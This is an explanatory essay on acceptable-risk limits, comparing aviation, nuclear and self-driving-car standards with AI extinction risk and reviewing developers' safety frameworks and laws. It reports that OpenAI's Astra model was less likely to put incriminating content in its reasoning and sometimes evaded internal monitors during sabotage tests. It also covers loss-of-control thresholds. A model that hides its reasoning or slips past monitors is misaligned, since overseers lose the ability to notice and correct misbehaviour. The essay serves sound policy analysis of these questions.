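Under American aviation guidance, any failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces this figure to a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document.

Regulators derived the number from accident records. The rate was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and they estimated that faults in the plane's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so they set a ceiling of 1 in 10 million per hour for all such faults together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or 1 in a billion per hour. A fleet that flew a million hours a year exactly at the overall ceiling would lose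 a plane to a system fault about once in ten years.

By the 3/*n* rule, testing alone can't show that a failure is this rare, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a plane has three hydraulic systems and can fly with any one of them. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion. But if a single event that disables all three happens once in 10 million hours, the real risk is about 100 times the limit. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines flight broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems.

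The calculation works for pumps and valves, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but not for software, which fails because of mistakes in its design. Aviation rules therefore don't require a failure probability for a flight-control program, but a process of design, review and testing that is more demanding when a failure would be more serious. Nobody directly demonstrates that the software meets the one-in-a-billion figure.

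### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

British nuclear regulators set two limits on the yearly risk of death to a member of the public. Above 1 in 10,000 the risk is unacceptable, and below 1 in a million it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator can stop only when the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

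The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the same limits for other industries. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes the upper limit as a matter of fairness, because everyone has a right to some protection. Regulators would normally rule out a risk above that limit whatever its benefits. Below it, they weigh costs against benefits. HSE justifies the lower limit by comparing it with ordinary life, in which the annual risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100.

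Actual risks are usually far below the upper limit. For workers, the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, but even in British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), the rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 13,000. Gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) still enforced gas safety firmly because some landlords were endangering tenants to avoid paying for simple checks.

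These limits can be applied directly to extinction risk from AI, because if a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. We can therefore compare that probability with the limit for individuals without deciding whether 8 billion deaths in one event are worse than 8 billion separate ones. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is in the tolerable range. The AI experts' median of 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is in the unacceptable range. Spreading the risk evenly probably understates it for the years when the most capable systems first arrive.

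Even if a risk were tolerable, the ALARP rule would require developers to do a lot to reduce it. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, cutting everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million is worth $80 billion a year. Developers would have to take any set of precautions that achieved this for less, and some that cost more.

Other countries' nuclear limits apply to the probability of accidents rather than deaths. Behrens and Özcan report that American operators must keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The French limit for core damage is 1 in 100,000. Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment building held and there were no immediate deaths.

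### Limits that tighten with the number of deaths

HSE also sets a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts extend such limits to other death tolls with an FN-curve, a graph of how often an accident might kill *N* or more people. If the permitted frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, it is

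$$F(N) = \frac{1}{5000} \times \frac{50}{N} = \frac{1}{100\,N}.$$

An accident that could kill 500 people would have to have a chance of less than 1 in 50,000 a year. For 8 billion deaths, the limit is 1 in 800 billion a year.

This last figure is hard to take literally. HSE based the limit on industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It cautions that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Extending the limit from 50 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the toll by 160 million. The result would also be lower than the natural risk from asteroids, since those large enough to cause a mass extinction strike about once in 100 million years.

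HSE gives this kind of limit less weight than its limits for individuals. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the only concern was the number of people who might die together. It expected operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

The extrapolation could also be too lenient, because extinction, unlike a chemical explosion, leaves no survivors to rebuild and have children. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have traditionally cut the permitted frequency a hundredfold, rather than tenfold, for each tenfold rise in deaths. Applying that slope to HSE's starting point gives a limit of about 1 in 10^20 a year for 8 billion deaths. The choice between the two limits makes no practical difference, since nobody could tell whether an AI system met either. The limit of 1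 in 10,000 for individuals is more useful because it needs no extrapolation.

### Self-driving cars

Rules for self-driving cars often compare them with human drivers. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government concluded that authorities should license automated driving only if it promised to cause less harm than human drivers. This standard, known as a positive risk balance, allows automated cars to cause some deaths if they prevent more, and it is the closest precedent for accepting an autonomous system because of its net benefit.

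A regulator could allow self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, or wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, compared these options and found that early deployment would usually save more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and self-driving cars could take over a quarter of the driving. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 1,000 lives a year. If a government waits ten years for cars that are 90 percent safer, about 10,000 people will die who would have survived with the first cars. It could instead allow the first cars now and have their software replaced later, so waiting gains nothing unless early use slows down progress. Kalra and Groves expect early use to speed up progress, because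 developers learn from what happens on the road.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied early crash data from the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis had driven without a human driver by January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the robotaxis had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, which had an interest in the result, but much of the data came from crash reports that American regulators require.

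The same data provide little evidence about deaths alone. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have about an even chance of driving 56.7 million miles without a death. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a lower rate takes about 250 million miles without a death. Robotaxis can cover that distance in a few years, and injuries provide useful evidence sooner.

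Companies and regulators have also been able to contain failures. In October 2023 a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from another company, Cruise. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some had illegally passed stopped school buses. All the cars had the same flaw, but Waymo could send the same update to all of them.

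A positive risk balance is therefore a reasonable test for many AI agents. A company could count how often its agents and its staff damage customer records, then switch to the agents if they do less damage. It would need to measure the severity of errors as well as their number, since an agent might make fewer small errors than staff but occasionally delete every record.

The test is much harder to apply to existential risk. There is no human error rate to compare with, so the natural comparison is humanity's total risk of extinction with and without the AI system. A system that added 2 percentage points of extinction risk but removed 3 points of risk from wars and pandemics would have a positive balance. But nobody can measure either number, and people would also need to ask whether a more closely supervised system could remove the same 3 points. The case for early deployment also fails,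 because nobody would be left to improve the system if it caused extinction.

### The proposals for AI on one annual scale

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has proposed some of the strictest numbers. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he argued that the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and other natural causes, and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year.

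He has also derived a similar limit from nuclear power. In an interview reposted as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million a year and concludes that the limit for extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. That meltdown figure is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit for core damage and 100 times stricter than the French one. Tightening the American or French limit by the same factor of 10 to 100 would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

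The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory also used nuclear power as a reference but proposed a far looser limit. Its 2024 article *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that a laboratory should be able to develop more general AI if it can show a regulator that the risk of losing control is below, "say, 0.002%" a year. The article describes this as the threshold that society accepts for reactors, but that figure lies between the French and American limits for core damage. More importantly, the article treats core damage, which may kill nobody, as equivalent to a permanent loss of human control.

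*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a longer paper from the same organisation, omits the number and recommends that government AI safety institutes decide what is unacceptable. The institutes could require developers to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, showing that risks are below quantified levels. Most of the treaty proposals the paper reviews instead limit the computing power used to train a model, with limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Such limits are easy to check but don't specify an accepted level of risk.

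In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote in February 2023 that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2 percent. He was describing what he would personally accept in this one bargain, and didn't propose the figure as a rule for companies. Some readers took it as his estimate of the actual danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson distinguishes the two, but also estimates the actual danger at about 2 percent. He gives a similar or higher probability that AI will play a central role in saving humanity.

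An older limit of this kind comes from the project to build the first atomic bomb. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton, who oversaw part of the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about 3 in a million. It isn't clear that anyone calculated such a probability.

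One-time risks like Aaronson's and Compton's don't have a natural annual rate. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, therefore separates yearly dangers from those tied to a single event. The table spreads each one-time risk evenly over ten years so that it can be compared with annual risks.

| Source | Limit as stated | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, extrapolated | None for extinction | 1 in 800 billion |
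| Russell, from nuclear power | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | The same |
| Russell, from natural risks | About 1 in 100 million a year | The same |
| Compton | 3 in a million, once | About 1 in 3 million |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 0.002% a year | 1 in 50,000 |
| British limit for any member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | The same |
| Aaronson | 2%, once | About 1 in 500 |

The AI Futures Project's cap of 1 percent a month for each company, at about 11 percent a year, is looser than any of these. At the other extreme, the risk scholar William Leiss argues in a forthcoming book that no benefit could justify even the remotest chance of extinction. This would be hard to follow consistently, since almost any large project might have some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty avoids choosing a tolerable probability by prohibiting superintelligence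 outright. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned about AI.)

A limit also needs a defined scope. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying a 2 percent limit separately to each new model. If every release carried that risk, extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases. Limits per flight-hour allow total deaths to rise with air traffic. A limit on existential risk should instead cover all developers together over a stated period, because humanity can go extinct only once.

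### Risks people choose and risks others impose

People may voluntarily accept a risk, such as that of mountaineering, that would be high enough to close a factory. HSE's upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, partly because workers have some choice about the job and are paid for it. People who take a risk voluntarily can also compare it with what they expect to gain, and stop if they change their mind.

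In 1969, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it than when others impose it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes him as a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept chosen risks about 1,000 times greater than imposed ones. He assumed that society had found the risks it was living with acceptable.

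Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues doubted this assumption. In a 1978 study, they asked people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each ought to be. The participants thought many of the existing risks were too high, so they hadn't accepted these risks just by living with them. They allowed more risk for activities with greater benefits, and for voluntary or familiar ones. The study supports a stricter standard for imposed risks, but not Starr's exact factor of 1,000.

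Similarly, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found in a survey in China that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. By Kalra and Groves's argument, this demand could lead to more deaths. But passengers give up control, and pedestrians never agreed to share the road with these cars, so both may reasonably ask for more than a slight improvement in average safety.

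The same AI system can pose both chosen and imposed risks. A programmer who lets an agent edit their own files has chosen the risk, and the main question is whether they understand it. If the agent can reach other companies' systems, it imposes a risk on people who may never have heard of it. An existential risk is almost entirely imposed, which is a reason not to apply the looser standard people use for risks they choose themselves.

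### Consent when everyone is exposed

*Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's warning that technology companies are gambling with humanity's future. Part of the objection is that the people at risk haven't agreed to it. Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump over an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, except that the driver asks the passengers first.

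Medical ethics requires a patient's informed consent, but this doesn't extend easily to 8 billion people. Häggström, drawing on Hansson, points out that if everyone had a veto, almost any large project would be impossible. Without one, people can't opt out, and it is misleading to say they consented. He concludes that AI companies instead need democratic approval from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

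Canvey Island is a modest example of how this might work. Experts estimated the risk, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers who answered to voters decided that the risk was just tolerable. Residents had no individual veto, but they knew who had made the decision and could vote against them. No government is accountable to everyone an AI catastrophe would kill, so a decision by the US or Chinese government would leave most of the world without a say. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Tiers* that without regulation, AI companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

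Voters also need to know the size of the risk. When HSE published its account of nuclear risks, some experts thought that numbers were too difficult for most people or would only provoke objections. HSE disagreed and wrote that the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks. Such an account is harder to give for AI because experts' estimates differ so much.

In a survey of 933 Australians, 94 percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (UQ News, 2026). The article puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and reports that experts' assessments of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher, or 30,000 times higher among AI experts. These multiples imply risks of about 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 1,000.

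The survey answer is evidence that people want a high standard, but it doesn't establish the right limit. A flight lasts a few hours, while a risk from AI may be spread over years, so the multiples depend on the periods compared. It is also easy to ask for more safety when the question doesn't mention what people would give up for it. A better survey would ask people to choose between, for example, earlier medical treatments with a higher risk of catastrophe and later treatments with a lower one.

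Even an ideal vote could impose harm on people who didn't agree to it. If voters rejected an AI system that would have cured a disease, some patients would die without having agreed to wait. Democratic approval makes a decision more legitimate, but voters still have to weigh the harm each choice would do to people.

### What planes and reactors have that AI lacks

At a 2025 meeting during the AI Action Summit in Paris, experts from nuclear power and aviation discussed these limits with AI developers and researchers. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants raised two main difficulties with applying them to AI. Frontier AI systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to foresee what harm they could do.

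Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it, which is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for a long record before setting limits for AI. Behrens and Özcan point out that other industries often adopted limits only after a disaster. For example, the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. AI developers can't wait for a disaster before limiting the risk of extinction.

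But the nuclear record also shows that calculated risks can be far from real ones. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the American limit of one per 10,000. Most of these reactors weren't subject to American rules, and three of the meltdowns had the same cause, the 2011 tsunami. Still, if engineers can misjudge reactors, whose physics they understand well, estimates for AI should have a much wider margin.

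The second, more serious difficulty is that a calculation can include only the failures that someone has thought of and classified correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had rated a malfunction of this software as less than catastrophic, so it didn't have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. Two planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Failures are probably even harder to anticipate for an AI agent, which may write code one day and negotiate a contract the next, than for an airliner, which has a fixed job and a fairly stable design.

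Caputo and colleagues suggest using numbers where the data allow and scenarios elsewhere. Cyberattacks are a good candidate for numbers because companies already report them and small attacks will probably come before large ones. Loss of control is a poor candidate because its possible outcomes vary widely.

A very strict limit can make the evidence worse. If the limit is 1 in 100 million but tests can rule out only risks above 1 in 1,000, the developer has to rely on argument for the remaining factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Participants at the Paris meeting said that a precise probability can hide the value judgments behind it, such as whose deaths count and what benefits would justify them.

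Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which AI capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a company might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model helps someone cause a major blackout, then estimate how skilled at hacking the model would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit. Testers can measure hacking skill much more reliably than the chance of a blackout. If the estimate linking the two is wrong, a model could pass every test even though its risk is above the limit.

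## What limits have AI developers and governments adopted?

AI developers have mostly named the AI capabilities that worry them and listed safeguards for each. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish detailed frameworks of this kind, but neither states the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. Aviation regulators, by contrast, first chose an acceptable accident rate and then worked out what that rate required of each part of a plane.

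### Limits on computing power, capability and risk

A limit could apply to the computing power used to train a model, to what the model can do, or to the risk it creates. Koessler and colleagues see a use for all three. A developer knows the computing power before training starts, but it predicts danger poorly, so it mainly helps to pick out models that need a closer look. Capability tests predict danger better. Risk estimates measure danger most directly but are the least reliable, so their main use would be in setting capability thresholds.

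Koessler and colleagues support using risk estimates partly because they help companies treat different risks consistently. Suppose a company's capability threshold for biology happens to allow a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, while its threshold for hacking allows a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an equally deadly blackout. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year from biology and 10 from hacking, so the company should probably move some of its safety budget to hacking. It can't notice this difference without estimating the risks. Koessler and colleagues also expect that setting a limit in advance would make motivated reasoning harder, for instance when a finished product is waiting for release.

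They accept that estimating risk from AI is extremely hard, and that someone has to decide how much harm a benefit is worth. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. That seems right, but unreliable risk estimates are a problem for capability thresholds too. A company that sets a capability threshold without estimating the risk is still guessing how much risk it allows, but without recording its guess.

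In May 2024, a month before Koessler and colleagues' paper, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define these thresholds by capability or by estimated risk. Twelve had published frameworks by late 2025, and most defined their thresholds by capability. Models have since started to cross the thresholds, so companies have had to act on their frameworks.

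### How three developers treat autonomy and loss of control

Anthropic last revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July and still listed that version as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table compares these versions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
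|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for AI research | Models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or AI has doubled the pace of progress | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Models could automate any Google team that works on AI, or have greatly sped up progress, for example twofold |
| Trigger for loss of control | Heavily used models with wide access could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe likelier | No separate threshold | A model is stealthy and aware enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control |
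| What must follow | A published report on the risk, with outside review in some cases | At "Critical", a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A safety case, and monitoring of the model's reasoning |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a safety group | Internal governance bodies |

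Anthropic's threshold for loss of control depends on what a model is allowed to do as well as what it can do. A model that only answers questions wouldn't meet it, but the same model might if Anthropic let it run the training of its successor. This suits decisions about autonomy, because a company can cross the threshold by widening an agent's access without training a new model. In 2025, OpenAI instead moved long-range autonomy and self-replication out of the categories that have thresholds, because it considered the ways they could cause harm too poorly understood to measure. It still treats both abilities as reasons to ask for more evidence about misalignment once a model is dangerous in some other way.

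Anthropic now has a weaker commitment to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors. The second is when all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same.

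OpenAI used to say that it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but it has dropped that rule (Fortune, 2025). Its current framework also lets it relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, to approve any decision that rests heavily on what rivals are doing. The two executives in the table can make other decisions alone.

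The two companies also differ on benefits. Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's test, which doesn't mention benefits, is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says how much risk a given benefit would justify or what probability of severe harm is small enough, so an executive could approve a risk of 1 percent or 0.01 percent under either framework.

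### How fast is too fast?

Developers have found the thresholds for AI research hard to apply, even though they are expressed as numbers. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold would trigger too late, because progress must run at five times its 2024 speed for several months. Seven months at that speed would bring almost three years' worth of progress, compared with 14 months' worth at Anthropic's figure of twice the normal speed. The critique also notes that OpenAI never defines a generation of progress, and that nobody outside the company tested GPT-5.5 in this category.

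It proposes halting when METR's 50 percent time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months of full-time work, or about 330 hours. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. If that doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach the threshold about 13 months later. Even if METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only about four months. The threshold would therefore be much easier to check than OpenAI's. It would be harder to show that the danger becomes unacceptable at a two-month horizon.

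Anthropic revised its own threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July version clarifies that AI has to raise the overall pace of progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools restore the old speed. AI has then doubled the pace, but the threshold isn't met, because Anthropic sees no reason to expect further acceleration. That is reasonable if the worry is a runaway increase in capabilities, but less reassuring if the worry is that people no longer understand or check the research, since that risk depends on how much of the work AI does. The threshold does cover the extreme case, because it is also met if models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

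METR's central estimate for October 2026 was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, almost exactly at the trigger. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, which is too uncertain to establish whether the company has passed the trigger. In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

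### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first had to act on a "Critical" rating in the summer of 2026. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level.

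Further tests removed most of the doubt. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that measures how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a single file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

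In this case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which Fortune (2026) reports it had not noticed for a week. It then held back its largest planned training run until August 28, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls. These measures delayed development significantly but did not fully halt it. OpenAI could reply that the requirement applied only once it had settled on the rating, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. On that reading, a developer could avoid a halt by specifying the safeguards before it finished the assessment.

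A more basic weakness is that the 2025 framework contained no standard for sufficient protection at the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it announced on August 18 that it would revise the document, it was already preparing Astra for release. The people who decided what protection was sufficient therefore knew which model their decision would affect, a problem that setting the threshold in advance should prevent.

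OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for training and internal use that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI says the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. OpenAI also monitors customers' agents, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these checks could stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have to review a flagged action, while in other companies' software built on the model,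 the task stops. OpenAI thus released a more capable model but gave it less autonomy than it could have had.

The evidence that these safeguards were sufficient is mixed. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting Astra to answer at least once. OpenAI relies on other layers, such as automated filters and restrictions on suspicious accounts, to stop people who persist. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many serious flags for misalignment as Sol. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade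 the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, which gave OpenAI somewhat less reason to trust that it would notice misbehavior.

With a risk threshold, OpenAI would have had to combine this evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 capable groups try to misuse the model in a year, each has a 2 percent chance of getting past every safeguard, and 1 in 100 of those that succeed cause severe harm. The yearly risk is then about 200 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 4 percent. If OpenAI's limit were 1 in 1,000, its safeguards would have to cut each group's chance of success from 2 percent to 0.05 percent. Outsiders could debate every input, which they can't do with a judgment that the risk is "sufficiently minimized".

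### Why the frameworks contain so few numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified.

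The scores measure what companies have committed to on paper, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly, and a company could raise its score with promises it later broke. The review also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But immature science can't explain all of the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, while the median company scored 18. This gap was widest in governance, where other industries offer plenty of examples to follow. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

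Anthropic has given the fullest reasons for avoiding fixed tests, buffers and lists of safeguards. It found that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers, or flag a model well before it was dangerous. In 2024 it dropped its requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold, because nobody could say what the right buffer was. It also came to see fixed lists of safeguards as too rigid, and now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its system is safe. OpenAI likewise bases its final judgment on all the evidence, partly because it thinks any single round of tests shows only the minimum a model can do.

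These are good reasons not to fix the tests and safeguards years ahead, but weaker reasons not to state a tolerable level of risk. A company can decide to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing thousands of people before it knows how it will measure that chance, just as aviation regulators set their limit before anyone had designed today's planes. Anthropic itself acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a strong argument may be very different from another's. Companies may also have a less principled reason not to publish a number, because it would help anyone suing them after an accident.

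### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

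Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must define measurable tiers of systemic risk based on capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates, and explain why they consider a given tier acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and can go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable. Loss of control is one of four dangers that every signatory must assess. The Code comes closer than any company's framework to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, but each developer still proposes its own acceptable level of risk, which the EU's AI Office can question.

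California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it includes a model that escapes its developer's control. It doesn't forbid any level of risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can be fined up to $1 million (about 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered) for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

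Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach. This separation may let a company set stricter limits than the law requires without being punished for breaking them, but a regulator may also have little power to enforce those limits.

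New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and in its policy Anthropic also favours having outside bodies judge whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went some way towards this. It would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage. It didn't specify what probability of such harm was unreasonable,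 so a court would have had to decide, quite possibly after the harm had happened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and they dropped the ban.

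## Does the answer change if rivals will go ahead anyway?

A limit that binds one company or one country leaves its rivals free to continue. Many developers think this changes how much risk they should accept, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause partly for this reason. On this view, a developer should consider its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what would exist if it held back.

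Suppose a careful company could build a system with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival would otherwise build a similar one with a 10 percent risk. If the careful company's system would take the place of the rival's, building it cuts the risk by 8 percentage points. If the company held back, it would also lose its profits and its say in how the industry develops. The same reasoning can apply to autonomy, for example when a laboratory stops reviewing its agents' research because it thinks a rival has already stopped.

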